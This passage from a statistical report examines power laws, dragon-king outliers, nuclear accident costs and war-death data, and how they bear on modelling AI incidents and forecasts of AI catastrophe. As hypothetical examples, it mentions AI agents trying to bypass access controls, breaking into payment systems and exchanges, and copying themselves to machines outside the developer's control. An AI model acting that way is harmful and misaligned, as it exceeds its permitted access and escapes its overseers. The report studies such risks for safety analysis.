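Researchers could test these groups as Yorio and Moore tested mines. For each company that uses agents, they would count its agents' blocked attempts to bypass access controls in one year and see whether the count predicted a successful break-in the next, adjusting for how much the company used agents. Too few companies develop the most advanced models for this test to work, so researchers would need records from thousands of companies that use those models. They would also have to adjust for how closely each company monitors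 its agents, because a company that logs every blocked attempt could look more dangerous than one that logs none, even if its agents are less likely to break into anything.

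## Whether the largest events follow the same distribution

Researchers need detailed investigations to compare the causes of small and large accidents, and AI incident reports rarely contain enough detail. Statisticians have instead used only the sizes of events, fitting a distribution to most of them and checking whether the largest ones fit it too. If they don't fit, the largest events may need a separate model.

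### How large one event can be by chance

An event that dwarfs all the others looks like a different kind of thing, but heavy tails produce such events routinely. Suppose severity follows a power law with a tail exponent *a* below 1, and the largest event in a long record has size M. On average, the record will contain about (M/x)^a events of size x or more, including the largest. Adding up the sizes of the smaller events by integration gives aM/(1 − a), so the total is about

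M + aM/(1 − a) = M/(1 − a)

When *a* is below 1, the expected ratio of the total to the largest event tends to 1/(1 − *a*) as the record grows. At *a* = 0.5 the ratio is 2, so one event commonly causes about half of all the harm. At *a* = 0.9 the ratio is 10. *Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples* (2018), which builds on a 1952 result by Darling, proves that the largest event's share falls steadily as *a* rises. When *a* is above 1, the share shrinks towards zero as the record grows. But according to *Large Deviations Of Sums Mainly Due To Just One Summand* (2021), an unusually large total, such as the harm in a bad year, is still mainly due to a single event whenever *a* is below 2.

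*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) estimates the cost of 174 nuclear accidents since 1946. The 2011 Fukushima disaster cost about $166 billion, nearly 60% of the total. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (Wheatley and Sornette, 2015) points out that a pure power law with a tail exponent of 0.4 would produce a share of that size.

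The gap between the two largest events can also be wide by chance. Under a power law with tail exponent a, the largest event is at least r times the size of the second largest with probability r^−a, however many events the record contains. Fukushima cost 5.2 times as much as Chernobyl. If a = 0.55, the value that Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette estimated for accidents since 1980, the chance of a gap at least that wide is 40%. Fukushima's size alone is therefore no evidence that it belongs to a separate population.

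### Fitting a power law

These calculations assume that the sizes follow a power law. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) sets out a widely used procedure for checking this. The paper reports the density exponent, *a* + 1, but the figures below are for *a*.

The analyst first chooses a cut-off, because few records follow a power law down to the smallest events. For each possible cut-off, the analyst discards the smaller events, fits a power law to the rest, and measures the largest distance between the fitted curve and the data. The analyst then chooses the cut-off that makes this distance smallest.

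The next step is to estimate *a* by maximum likelihood, which means finding the value that makes the observed sizes most probable. For n events of sizes x₁ to xₙ above a cut-off m, this is

a = n / [ln(x₁/m) + … + ln(xₙ/m)]

Suppose the cut-off is $1 million and the losses are $1.2 million, $1.5 million, $2 million, $4 million and $30 million. The logarithms add up to 6.07, so *a* is 5/6.07 = 0.82. The standard error is about a/√n, or 0.37.

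Many researchers have instead drawn a straight line through a histogram on logarithmic axes. Clauset and colleagues tried this on 10,000 artificial events with a true tail exponent of 1.5. The histograms gave estimates between 0.2 and 0.5, and the error bars did not reveal the error.

Any data can be fitted with a power law, so the analyst then tests the fit. The analyst simulates thousands of datasets from the fitted power law, refits each one, and counts how many lie further from their own fitted curve than the real dataset does from its curve. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if 10% or fewer do. Passing is weak evidence when there are few events, because artificial datasets of 100 or fewer events typically passed even when they came from quite different distributions.

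The final step is to compare the power law with other distributions, such as the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. The analyst calculates how probable the data are under each distribution and checks whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.

Clauset and colleagues applied the procedure to 24 datasets that people had thought might follow power laws, and 17 passed the test of fit. The power law fitted convincingly better than every alternative for only one dataset, the frequency of words in *Moby-Dick*. They could rule out the lognormal for only one dataset, the sizes of web downloads, which the power law also fitted badly.

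A power law that fits the largest events is no reason to pool them with smaller ones, because the fit covers only events above a cut-off. In the terrorism dataset, the power law began at 12 deaths, which left 547 of the 9,101 attacks. For American wildfires, the fitting procedure kept 521 of 203,785 fires.

### Rivals that disagree beyond the data

Distributions that fit a record equally well can lead to very different forecasts of larger events. Suppose a database contains 100 losses of at least $10,000. One analyst fits a power law with a = 1. Another fits the upper part of a lognormal distribution in which the logarithm of the loss, in units of $10,000, has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 2.

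| Size of loss | Expected number, power law | Expected number, lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 or more | 10 | 9.9 |
| $1 million or more | 1 | 0.3 |
| $10 million or more | 0.1 | 0.003 |
| $100 million or more | 0.01 | 0.000007 |

A record this small would often not show which analyst is right. There is a 37% chance that no loss reaches $1 million if the power law is correct, and a 26% chance that at least one does if the lognormal is correct. Yet the two forecasts for losses of $100 million differ by a factor of about 1,500.

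More data makes it easier to tell which distribution the largest events follow, but sometimes not enough to settle the question. *Characterization of the frequency of extreme events by the Generalized Pareto Distribution* covers earthquakes in 18 seismic zones between 1977 and 2000, and concludes that it is practically impossible to choose between the proposed forms for the end of the tail. AI incident databases mostly depend on what journalists report, rather than on instrument measurements like those seismologists use.

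### Dragon kings

Sornette (2009), in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, argues that some events are too large to fit even a heavy-tailed distribution. He calls them dragon kings, "king" for their size and "dragon" because their origin differs from that of smaller events. The usual explanation is a feedback that operates only occasionally and makes an event keep growing when it would normally have stopped.

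The opposing view is that events of every size grow in the same way, so a large earthquake is a small one that happened not to stop. Pooled analysis suits that view, but dragon kings would need a separate model.

*Robust Statistical Tests of Dragon-Kings beyond Power Law Distributions* (Pisarenko and Sornette, 2011) presents a test for dragon-kings, extreme values that don't follow the same distribution as the rest, and applies it to city sizes. London was an outlier among British cities and Paris among French urban areas, but no German city was.

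To run the test, the analyst ranks the events from largest to smallest, takes the gap between the logarithms of each pair of neighboring sizes, and multiplies it by the rank of the larger event. Under a power law, these weighted gaps have the same average, 1/a, at every rank. If the gaps near the top are much larger than the rest, the largest events may be outliers. The following table applies this test to the costliest nuclear accidents since 1980.

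| Accident | Cost | Weighted gap to the next accident |
|---|---|---|
| Fukushima, 2011 | $166.1 billion | 1 × ln(166.1/32.1) = 1.6 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | $32.1 billion | 2 × ln(32.1/15.5) = 1.5 |
| Tsuruga, Japan, 1995 | $15.5 billion | 3 × ln(15.5/2.1) = 6.0 |
| Athens, Alabama, 1985 | $2.1 billion | |

The three gaps average 3.0, compared with about 1.6 for the remaining accidents. A single power law would produce a contrast at least this strong about 10% of the time. Wheatley and colleagues also got p-values around 0.1 with a range of cut-offs. Most of the evidence comes from the gap below Tsuruga, and very little from the gap from Chernobyl up to Fukushima. If Tsuruga had cost $5 billion, the 10% probability would rise to about 15%.

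Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge having too few accidents to describe a separate group of costs. They also tried a model with a heavier tail above $1.1 billion, where a = 0.4. With their highest estimate of the accident rate, this model raised the loss that has a 1% chance of being exceeded in a year from $116 billion to $332 billion. But the 0.4 comes from five accidents and has a standard error of 0.19, so it is compatible with the 0.55 they used for smaller accidents.

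The evidence is stronger for the amount of radiation released. Among the 15 largest releases, Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and the Soviet site Kyshtym formed a cluster. Each was at least roughly 100 times larger than the fifth-largest release. Wheatley and colleagues found that a power law with a separate group at the top fitted better than a power law alone (p = 0.04). Wheatley and Sornette report the same fitted values but a p-value of 0.01, which rises to 0.06 when they include the 20 largest releases.

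The gap test found no significant outliers in the radiation data (p = 0.13 and 0.33). Wheatley and Sornette explain that the test is weak when outliers are close together, because the gaps between them are small. This is a fair reason to use another test, but an analyst who picks the test after seeing where the points lie will find outliers by chance more often than the p-value implies.

A wrong baseline can also produce false alarms. Wheatley and Sornette simulated samples of 30 events, with no outliers, from a distribution with a slightly heavier tail than the one they assumed. A standard comparison failed to show that the assumed distribution was wrong half the time. In that situation, the outlier tests gave false alarms 30% to 50% of the time instead of the intended 10%. Sornette and Ouillon (2012), in *Dragon-kings*, see clear evidence of dragon kings in many systems, but call the field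 "very delicate and difficult", partly because data are scarce.

### The change after Three Mile Island

Wheatley and colleagues also looked for changes over time. They searched English-language newspapers, journals and official documents for accidents that killed someone or caused at least $50,000 in damage. They included mines and fuel plants as well as reactors. Each accident's cost covered clean-up, evacuation, lost output and fines, plus $6 million for each death. To study severity, they kept only accidents that cost more than $20 million, because people report smaller ones less reliably.

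| | Before 1980 | Since 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents above $20 million | 44 | 59 |
| Median cost | $283 million | $77 million |
| Shape of the tail | Thin, exponential | Power law, *a* about 0.55 |
| Costliest accident | $8.2 billion | $166.1 billion |

A standard test of whether the two groups share a distribution gave a p-value of 0.015. The number of accidents per reactor fell from the 1970s onwards. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that reforms after the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979 reduced moderate accidents, while extreme ones became more frequent. If so, a pooled trend would have made reactors look safer while hiding the increase in extreme accidents.

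The evidence for fewer moderate accidents is better than the evidence for more extreme ones, which depends heavily on three accidents that cost more than $15 billion, all after 1980. If those three had been scattered at random among the 103 accidents, there would still have been an 18% chance that they all fell after 1980. Wheatley and colleagues also appear to have chosen 1980 after seeing a change in a plot of the costs, which makes the p-value of 0.015 weaker evidence.

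The tail looks quite different if one distribution is fitted to the whole period. The exponent is then 0.27 between $20 million and $800 million and 0.87 above that. This makes the largest accidents rarer than extrapolating from the moderate ones would predict, whereas dragon kings would make them more common. A lognormal fits about equally well.

The data have other weaknesses. Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge that the industry may have reported more small accidents after Three Mile Island, which would lower the median cost even if plants became no safer. Five of the eleven costliest accidents before 1980 happened at one British site, Sellafield, so the earlier figures depend heavily on cost estimates for that site. An accident's cost also depends on where it happens. Fukushima caused about sixty times as much damage as Three Mile Island, although it released less radiation.

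Some nuclear experts object more broadly that the accident record never comes from a single stable process, because engineers change reactors after each major accident and the next one happens to a different kind of plant. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers' clients also learn from their losses, yet insurers still find reliable patterns.

Severity scales with a top level can hide how large the largest events are. The official International Nuclear Event Scale stops at level 7, but Fukushima would need a level between 10 and 11 to match its cost. The MIT Tracker's five-level scale for AI incidents has the same limitation.

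### What the shape of a distribution reveals about causes

Even if losses fit a power law perfectly, that would not show that small and large events have the same causes. Suppose a database contains four unrelated kinds of AI incident, and the losses from each have a thin, exponential tail.

| Kind of incident | Number of incidents | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots grant mistaken refunds | 1,000 | $10,000 |
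| Criminals clone executives' voices | 100 | $100,000 |
| Agents break into payment systems | 10 | $1 million |
| Agents infiltrate a cryptocurrency exchange | 1 | $10 million |

Together they should produce about 469 losses above $10,000, 47 above $100,000, 4.6 above $1 million and 0.4 above $10 million. The numbers fall by a factor of about ten at each step, as they would under a single power law with a = 1. A regulator that eliminated the refunds and the voice scams would cut the number of losses above $10,000 by 98%, but the number above $1 million by only 0.1%.

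Pooling many kinds of incident with exponentially distributed losses produces a power-law tail if the inverse of the average loss follows a gamma distribution across kinds. This holds for any parameters of the gamma distribution.

It is also unsafe to infer from a break in the record that the events have different causes, since incomplete reporting can create a break even when they all have the same cause. Suppose the true losses follow a power law with a = 1, and 1,000 of them are at least $10,000. Companies must report losses of $1 million or more, but only one in five smaller losses becomes public.

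| Size of loss | True number | Recorded number |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 or more | 1,000 | 208 |
| $100,000 or more | 100 | 28 |
| $1 million or more | 10 | 10 |
| $10 million or more | 1 | 1 |

The recorded number falls from 208 to 28 over the first step. An analyst who extended that pattern would expect about four losses above $1 million and find ten. The excess of six appears only because smaller losses are missing from the data, but an analyst might mistake it for evidence of dragon kings. Laws that require reports only of severe AI incidents could create the same break in any database that combined those reports with news stories.

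Wheatley and Sornette found this kind of gap in a record of 1,368 epidemics since 1900, where many small early outbreaks are missing. They therefore used epidemics since 1960 as the baseline, and found that older ones with more than 10,000 deaths were far too large to fit it. But sanitation, vaccines and antibiotics had improved in the meantime, and the older epidemics may be outliers for that reason, even if they spread in much the same way as smaller epidemics of their time.

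Real outliers can have different causes too. Wheatley and Sornette looked for unusually large price falls within a single day in 11 stock-index futures and found outliers in eight. In several European markets, the largest fall coincided with the London bombings of 7 July 2005. In the American markets, the largest was the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which they attribute to instability within the market. The test flagged both events, although only the flash crash fits the idea of runaway feedback.

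To tell these explanations apart, researchers need evidence about how the events happened. For AI agents, they could check whether large break-ins involved a step that small ones lacked, such as an agent copying itself to other machines. Predictions would also help. In *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025), Sornette reports that his group warned of the 2006 peak in American house prices and of major falls in the Chinese stock market. Successful warnings would support the idea that these events build up in a recognisable way, but a fair test would also count false alarms.

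## What war statistics show and how far they apply to AI

Wars have a longer record than nuclear accidents, and researchers have argued for decades about whether one statistical law describes both small and large wars, whether to combine wars with different causes, and whether a long quiet period means that the risk has fallen. The same questions arise for AI incidents. Some forecasters have used figures from war research to check estimates of the chance that AI will kill a large share of humanity.

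### Richardson's law

The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953) thought that deadly quarrels of every size, from homicides to world wars, followed the same statistical patterns. In his model, new wars begin at random at a constant average rate, and the number of deaths per war follows a power law. If he was right, an analyst could use data on homicides to learn about world wars.

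Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested the model on the Correlates of War dataset, which has 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003. Their battle deaths range from 1,000, the minimum for inclusion, to 16.6 million in the Second World War. A power law fits the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, and easily passes the usual test of fit (p = 0.78). Clauset reports a density exponent of 1.53, so the tail exponent *a* is 0.53. In this range, wars at least ten times as deadly are therefore only about 3.4 times rarer.

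Wars with fewer than 7,061 deaths don't follow the same pattern, which Clauset says may mean that smaller wars arise differently. His result therefore supports a much narrower claim than Richardson's. One law may cover the deadlier half of wars between states, but the test didn't cover riots or homicides.

Clauset puts the chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War at 43% per century. A simpler calculation gives almost the same answer. A new war has begun every 1.91 years on average, so a century should bring about 52. If one war in 95 is that deadly, the chance of at least one is

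1 − (94/95)^52 = 42%

This simple version depends entirely on one war, and a single event in 181 years is compatible with a chance per century of anywhere from 1% to 95%. The fitted power law also uses the other 50 wars above the cut-off. It gives about 37%, with a range of roughly 15% to 74% due to uncertainty in the exponent. As with any pooled estimate, the narrower range is valid only if all 51 wars follow the same law.

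### The long peace

Large wars have been rare since 1945. Some scholars think trade, alliances and democracy have made them less likely, while others think the rarity could be due to chance. Clauset counts a war as large if it is in the deadliest quarter of the record, with at least 26,625 battle deaths.

| Period | Large wars that began | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
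| 1914–1939 (part of the row above) | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

To find out how often luck would produce such a lull, Clauset simulated thousands of histories in which the risk never changed. He kept the real starting dates and gave each war a size drawn at random from the 95 recorded sizes. In 62% of the simulated histories, some stretch of 64 years had five or fewer large wars.

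That figure is the chance that a lull appears somewhere in 181 years, which is much higher than the chance that one begins right after 1945. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) reports 38 interstate wars since 1946. If each had a one-in-four chance of being large, the chance of five or fewer large ones would be about 6%.

Someone who predicted in 1945 that nuclear weapons would prevent large wars could reasonably cite the 6%, but someone who noticed the quiet period first and then looked for an explanation should use a figure closer to 62%. Neither figure is strong evidence that the risk of large wars has fallen.

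Clauset also estimates that if large wars kept starting every 12.8 years, the postwar pattern would take about 100 more years to become statistically significant. Even with no large wars after 2003, it would take only a few decades less. He accepts that the risk may have changed since 1945, but argues that it can't have changed dramatically.

A steady total can also hide changes that cancel out. Clauset suggests that Europe may have become more peaceful while wars became more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia.

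A quiet period may be more informative for a particular pair of countries. *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues, 2023) found that the gaps between conflicts within pairs of states from 1816 to 2014 follow a power law. If so, the chance of a new conflict falls the longer a peace lasts. A pair at peace for 40 years would be about half as likely to fight in the next year as a pair at peace for 20. Pairs with little reason to fight would also tend to have the longest gaps, so the pattern could appear even if peace itself doesn't make a pair safer.

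Adjusting for population makes the long peace look more impressive, because the world has grown so much in 200 years that deaths per person nearly always appear to fall. Clauset objects that this adjustment assumes every person adds equally to the violence, which would mean that doubling Canada's population makes a war in Yemen deadlier. Dividing AI break-ins by all AI use would have the same fault, since a billion extra conversations about recipes would make agents look safer.

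### The shadow mean

Cirillo and Taleb's 565 conflicts are much more varied. They cover 2,000 years and include civil wars and the killings under Stalin and Mao, and the death counts include civilians. Cirillo and Taleb say that these conflicts don't all share the same causes, but they pool them because they want to measure the tail rather than explain it. Their shape parameter of 1.50 corresponds to a tail exponent of 0.67, not far from Clauset's 0.53.

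Any tail exponent below 1 implies an infinite average, which is impossible here because no war can kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb deal with this by stretching the scale so that the world's population is at infinity. If y is the number of deaths, L the threshold and H the world's population (7.2 billion in 2015), the stretched value is

z = L − H × ln[(H − y)/(H − L)]

This stretching hardly changes the death tolls of the wars on record. A toll of 73 million becomes 73.4 million. But the toll of a war that killed half of humanity would rise from 3.6 billion to 5 billion, and that of a war that killed 99% would rise to 33 billion. Cirillo and Taleb fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the stretched values and then convert it back into real deaths. This gives a finite average, which they call the shadow mean.

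For conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths, scaled to today's population, the recorded average is 17.7 million deaths and the shadow mean is 36.9 million. With other thresholds, the shadow mean is between 1.9 and 2.9 times the recorded average. The recorded average is lower because records from heavy-tailed distributions typically lack the rarest and largest events. An insurer that set premiums from the average AI loss so far could underestimate expected losses for the same reason.

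With Cirillo and Taleb's fitted values, more than half of the shadow mean comes from wars that would kill a larger share of humanity than any on record. The deadliest recorded war by that measure, in third-century China, killed about 19%. If something reliably stopped wars from exceeding that share, most of the correction would disappear.

Cirillo and Taleb also doubt that the long peace shows a fall in risk. Conflicts with at least 5 million deaths have been 93 years apart on average, so at a constant rate a gap of 60 years or more would happen about 52% of the time. When they scale deaths to today's population, more conflicts pass 5 million, the average gap shrinks to 35 years, and the probability of a gap of 60 years or more falls to 18%.

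The gaps in the unscaled data also vary more than a constant rate would produce. On average, a gap differs from the mean by 114 years, compared with an expected 68. Ancient wars missing from the data could explain this, as could a rate that changed over 2,000 years. Cirillo and Taleb find a constant rate plausible for the last 500 years, when records are better.

### Whether to combine civil and interstate wars

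Civil wars were about three times as common as interstate wars between 1823 and 2003, so including them would have given Clauset a much larger sample. He left them out because they have different causes and fewer of them become very large. He accepted a less precise estimate to keep his sample to one kind of war. Cirillo and Taleb instead pooled different kinds of war.

Six years later, Clauset and colleagues found a way to use civil wars without treating them as the same thing. They looked at how wars grow from year to year, using yearly estimates of battle deaths from 1946 to 2008. For each pair of consecutive years they calculated an escalation factor:

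λ = deaths in the next year / deaths in this year

A four-year war with 1,000 deaths a year kills 4,000 people. If annual deaths instead rise tenfold after the first year and then stay constant, the war kills 31,000.

The team had 1,415 of these factors from civil wars and 97 from interstate wars. The two sets looked alike (p = 0.16), although 97 factors are too few to reveal a small difference. A tenfold rise was about as likely as a tenfold fall. With each extra year of fighting, deaths had roughly a 10% chance of at least doubling and a 1% chance of rising at least tenfold.

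Once a civil war passed about 500 deaths a year, it tended to shrink the next year, but large interstate wars showed no such tendency. Clauset and colleagues suggest that this is because rebels run out of recruits and money, while states can conscript soldiers, raise taxes and bring in allies.

They then simulated civil wars. For each one, they drew a duration and a first-year death toll at random from the record, then multiplied the deaths by a randomly drawn escalation factor each year. The simulated wars closely matched real civil wars in size. When they left out the escalation factors, the simulation produced too few wars with between 1,000 and 100,000 deaths.

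The interstate data were too sparse for the same method, so the team used the escalation factors from civil wars, removed the tendency of large wars to shrink, and multiplied first-year deaths by 20. This version came close to matching the data but produced too few of the very largest wars. A version with two escalation factors per year did better.

This is a linked model that shares the year-to-year changes, which look similar in both kinds of war, and keeps the starting size and the limits on growth separate. The evidence is weaker for the interstate version, which the researchers had to adjust, than for the civil-war version, which had no fitted parameters. This model is still a better argument for borrowing than a similarity between two severity curves, because the researchers checked the part they borrowed.

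The model also shows that a war's final size is very hard to predict at the start. In simulations of a hypothetical US civil war starting in 2025, the most common result was around 10,000 battle deaths, but most totals fell between 1,000 and 1 million.

An AI version would need to track harm over time. For a break-in by an agent, an analyst would want to know how many machines the agent had reached after each hour. An analyst who had only the final total couldn't tell whether large break-ins started large, lasted longer or sped up.

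### What counts as a war death

War datasets differ in which conflicts they include and whose deaths they count. Our World in Data's *How major sources collect data on conflicts and conflict deaths* compares the main ones.

| Dataset | Period | Smallest conflict included | Deaths counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlates of War (wars) | From 1816 | 1,000 deaths in a year | Combatants, including deaths from disease and starvation |
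| Project Mars | From 1800 | 500 deaths | Combatants killed in fighting |
| Conflict Catalog | 1400–2000 | 32 deaths in a year | Combatants and civilians, including deaths from disease and starvation |
| Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) | From 1989 | 25 deaths in a year | Combatants and civilians killed in fighting |

These choices matter even for the best-documented events. The Correlates of War records 16.6 million deaths in the Second World War, while Cirillo and Taleb's data has about 73 million, mainly because only the second figure includes civilians. Datasets also differ in what they count as a state. For the period until 1919, the Correlates of War counts a country as a state only if it had diplomatic relations with both France and Britain. Our World in Data notes that the same war can count as interstate in one dataset and as something else in another.

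Mexico in 2021 seems to be an extreme case. Researchers from the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project (ACLED) counted 6,739 civilian deaths there and claimed that UCDP had recorded only 28. Öberg (2025), in *Measurement Sophistry*, replies that the 28 deaths are from only one of UCDP's categories, deliberate attacks on unarmed civilians by organised groups. Civilians can also die in fighting between gangs, which UCDP puts in another category.

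UCDP recorded almost 19,000 deaths in Mexico that year. It identified 110 of the dead as civilians and 262 as gang members, and classed the rest as unknown. ACLED recorded only about 8,300 deaths. Öberg directs UCDP, so he is defending his own dataset, but his critics' figures support him on UCDP's total. The critics described the 28 deaths as 0.15% of that total, which implies about 18,700 deaths.

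ACLED recorded 240 times as many civilian deaths in the comparison its researchers chose, while UCDP recorded more than twice as many deaths overall. Much of the disagreement is about how to label victims when it is unclear from the sources who they were. People who compile an AI incident database have to make similar decisions when a news report leaves out how much money a victim lost or whether an AI system caused the loss.

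Öberg also argues directly against pooling, because combining every form of political violence helps researchers find causes only if all the forms have the same causes. Conflicts over territory have different causes from conflicts over who governs, so riots and gang killings only add noise for someone studying civil war.

Small events are also easier to miss. Öberg cites a study that compared ACLED with the records of a United Nations mission in Darfur. Both had recorded troop movements, but no movement appeared in both. If an analyst had used troop movements to predict battles, the result would have depended heavily on which record they chose.

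### Extrapolating from wars to human extinction

Some forecasters have used the power law to estimate the chance of a war that kills everyone. The power law fitted by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller implies that 1 war in 200 would be at least twice as deadly as the Second World War, and that about 3 in 10,000 would kill 8 billion people. One forecaster combined such figures with the historical rate of wars, made some allowance for war having become less likely since 1945, and put the chance of an extinction-level war this century at about 1%.

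A critic argued that this was far too high, because the tail of the distribution probably bends downwards and a power law fitted to all wars would miss the bend. He fitted 111 types of distribution to the worst 10% of years from 1816 to 2014, measured by the share of the world's population that died as combatants, and his estimates varied enormously.

| Method | Chance of extinction from war per year |
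|---|---|
| The original forecaster's estimate, based on a power law for wars | 1 in 8,100 |
| Power law fitted to the worst 10% of years | 1 in 8,200 |
| Generalised Pareto distribution fitted to the same years | 0 |
| Median of the 100 best-fitting distributions | 1 in 16 trillion |
| Mean of the same 100 distributions | 1 in 760 |

The critic preferred the median, but his own mean gives a risk about ten times higher than the estimate he was criticising. The first two rows are almost identical, so restricting the data to the worst years barely changed the power-law estimate. Nearly all the disagreement comes from the choice of distribution and from how the critic combined the results.

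Both the median and the simple mean have problems. If one of the distributions is correct and nobody knows which, probability theory favours a mean weighted by how likely each one is. Even a small chance of a heavy tail adds a lot of risk, and the median discards that possibility. The simple mean gives equal weight to every distribution in a software library, though nobody has a good reason to think they are equally likely.

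There isn't enough data to settle the matter. Up to 12 of the roughly 20 years in the worst 10% could be from the two world wars, and years in the same war are not independent. A bend in the tail is also hard to judge by eye, because chance affects the largest few events most.

Another objection to the critic's method is that it would give a tiny risk for asteroids too. Hardly anyone has died from an asteroid in the past 200 years, but geologists know from much older evidence that large ones hit the Earth. The critic replied that wars have come much closer to killing everyone than recent asteroids have, so the extrapolation is shorter. That is true, but combatant deaths in the worst year of war in his data were only about 0.15% of the world's population. Extrapolating from that to extinction still requires knowledge of weapons, food supplies and how wars spread.

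### A war exponent applied to AI

The same critic used the war data to challenge a forecast about AI. Another forecaster guessed that AI had a 30% chance of causing human extinction and that superintelligent AI had perhaps a 20% chance of arriving within ten years. Multiplying these gives a 6% chance of extinction within about a decade.

The critic took 1.60, the average exponent from several studies of war deaths, and calculated that a disaster has a 10^−1.60 = 2.5% chance of becoming ten times as large. If 6% is the chance that everyone dies, the chance that at least a tenth of humanity dies would be

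0.06 / 0.025 = 239%

A probability can't exceed 100%, so the calculation seems to show that 6% is far too high for anyone who accepts the power law.

But 1.60 is a density exponent. The studies behind it report exponents between 1.35 and 1.74, using the same convention as Clauset's 1.53. Braumoeller's figures provide another check. His probability falls by a factor of about 17 as battle deaths increase about 240 times, from twice the toll of the Second World War to 8 billion. That implies a tail exponent of about 0.5. With a tail exponent of 1.5, the probability would have fallen by a factor of about 3,700.

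The correct tail exponent is therefore 0.60, and the impossible result came from using the wrong one. With an exponent of 0.60, a disaster has a 25% chance of becoming ten times as large, so the chance that at least a tenth of humanity dies is 0.06/0.25, or about 24%.

The correction doesn't fully rescue the forecast, though. A power law also predicts how many smaller disasters there should be.

| Share of humanity killed | Deaths | Expected AI disasters in a decade, *a* = 1.60 | Expected AI disasters in a decade, *a* = 0.60 |
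|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8 billion | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| At least 10% | 800 million | 2.4 | 0.24 |
| At least 1% | 80 million | 95 | 0.95 |
| At least 0.001% | 80,000 | 6 million | 60 |

Even with the right exponent, a 6% chance of extinction implies about 60 AI disasters in the decade, each killing at least 80,000 people. Nothing like that has happened. By comparison, the Boeing crashes in the AI Incident Database killed 346 people.

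The forecaster in this exchange argued that AI deaths won't follow a power law, because superintelligent AI would probably kill either everyone or nobody. On this view, war data are irrelevant. The calculation shows that a 6% chance of extinction is hard to reconcile with a war-like power law, but it can't show which of the two is wrong.

### Which parts of the comparison hold

War researchers mostly measure severity in deaths. AI incidents involve stolen money, lost data, discrimination and occasionally deaths, and no method of putting these harms on a single scale would satisfy everyone. An analyst could fit a power law to financial losses alone, but would have no reason to expect the same exponent as for war deaths.

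Clauset's war data also include no routine events, so they offer little support for using scams or chatbot errors to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. They can still help an analyst decide whether to combine disasters of different sizes.

Historians are unlikely to have missed a modern war with a million deaths. To test the effect of missing conflicts, Cirillo and Taleb randomly removed up to 10% of those with more than 25,000 deaths and repeated this 100,000 times. The theoretical average death toll remained infinite in more than 99% of cases. This suggests that the result holds when conflicts are missing at random, but the test doesn't cover selective reporting, which is a bigger problem for AI incidents.

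Wars grow because opponents respond to each other. A biased benefits algorithm has no opponent, and its harm grows with the number of people it assesses and the time before someone corrects it. An AI agent's break-in is more like a war, since defenders try to shut the agent out while it looks for other ways in. Civil wars tend to shrink once they get large, but interstate wars don't. Which kind the break-in resembles would depend on things like whether the developer can cut off the agent's access. An agent that had copied itself to machines outside the developer's control might not be limited in this way.

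Many AI incidents also have a much lower limit on harm than wars do. An assistant that deletes files can't destroy more than it has access to, and a thief can't take more from an exchange than it holds. The limit for wars is the world's population, which matters only for the most extreme forecasts. Cirillo and Taleb found that setting it at 9 billion instead of 7.2 billion raised their shadow mean by less than 10%. Fitting one power law with no upper limit to all AI incidents would overestimate the largest possible losses for some systems and might underestimate them for others.

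The lesson about quiet periods applies even more strongly to AI. Clauset could assume a constant rate of war because the record from 1823 to 2003 is consistent with one. He calls this a mystery, given how much the world changed over that time. The same assumption isn't justified for AI, because both the systems and the amount of use are changing quickly.

Suppose the use of AI agents doubles every year and the risk per use stays the same. Next year will then have as much use as the previous ten years combined. If those ten years passed without a catastrophe, the rule of three gives an upper bound of three catastrophes for next year alone, compared with 0.3 if use had been constant. Ten years without a catastrophe therefore rule out very little when use is growing this fast. The bound would be even higher if newer agents were more dangerous per use, and lower if safeguards improved.

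## Where near misses belong

A count of catastrophes records zero for a year in which one nearly happened, so anyone who wants to learn from that year has to decide how to treat near misses. A near miss is routine if graded by realised severity (the harm it did), but it may be among the worst events on record if graded by potential severity (the harm it could plausibly have done). An analyst who wants to separate severe incidents from routine ones must first choose between these measures, and the choice can move some of the most informative events from one group to the other.

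### Killed and almost killed

CSET's first harm scale for the AI Incident Database (AIID) puts near misses in the same categories as actual harm. According to the database, harm is "severe" when a small number of people "were or were almost gravely injured or killed", and "critical" when many people were killed or almost killed. The OECD's definitions separate the two by classifying near misses as hazards.

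Suppose self-driving cars kill one pedestrian in a year and narrowly miss nine others. That makes ten severe incidents on the CSET scale, but one serious incident and nine hazards under the OECD's definitions. The next year, better brakes turn the death into a tenth near miss. The CSET count stays at ten, so someone who saw only that count would miss the improvement. The OECD's count of serious incidents falls to zero, which would hide the fact that the cars still head for pedestrians as often as before.

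CSET's annotators also noted whether each event was a near miss, which should let an analyst separate near misses from incidents that caused harm. But of 100 incidents, they marked 41 as harm caused, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear. The severity grades have gaps too. Eight of the incidents involved a death, but at most seven received one of the top two grades, because the other 93 were graded moderate or lower, or unclear. At least one fatal incident must therefore have a lower grade or be marked unclear.

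The OECD's approach has a different weakness. Once an event does a little harm, it counts as an incident and its grade reflects only that harm. Wei and Heim classify the stage an event reached separately from its type. In their scheme, a hazard is a flaw in a system, a situation is a flaw exposed to the outside world, and either can lead to a near miss or a harm event. Their scheme still leaves out a common case, an event that does minor harm and is also a near miss for something much worse.

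### Scoring near misses at nuclear plants

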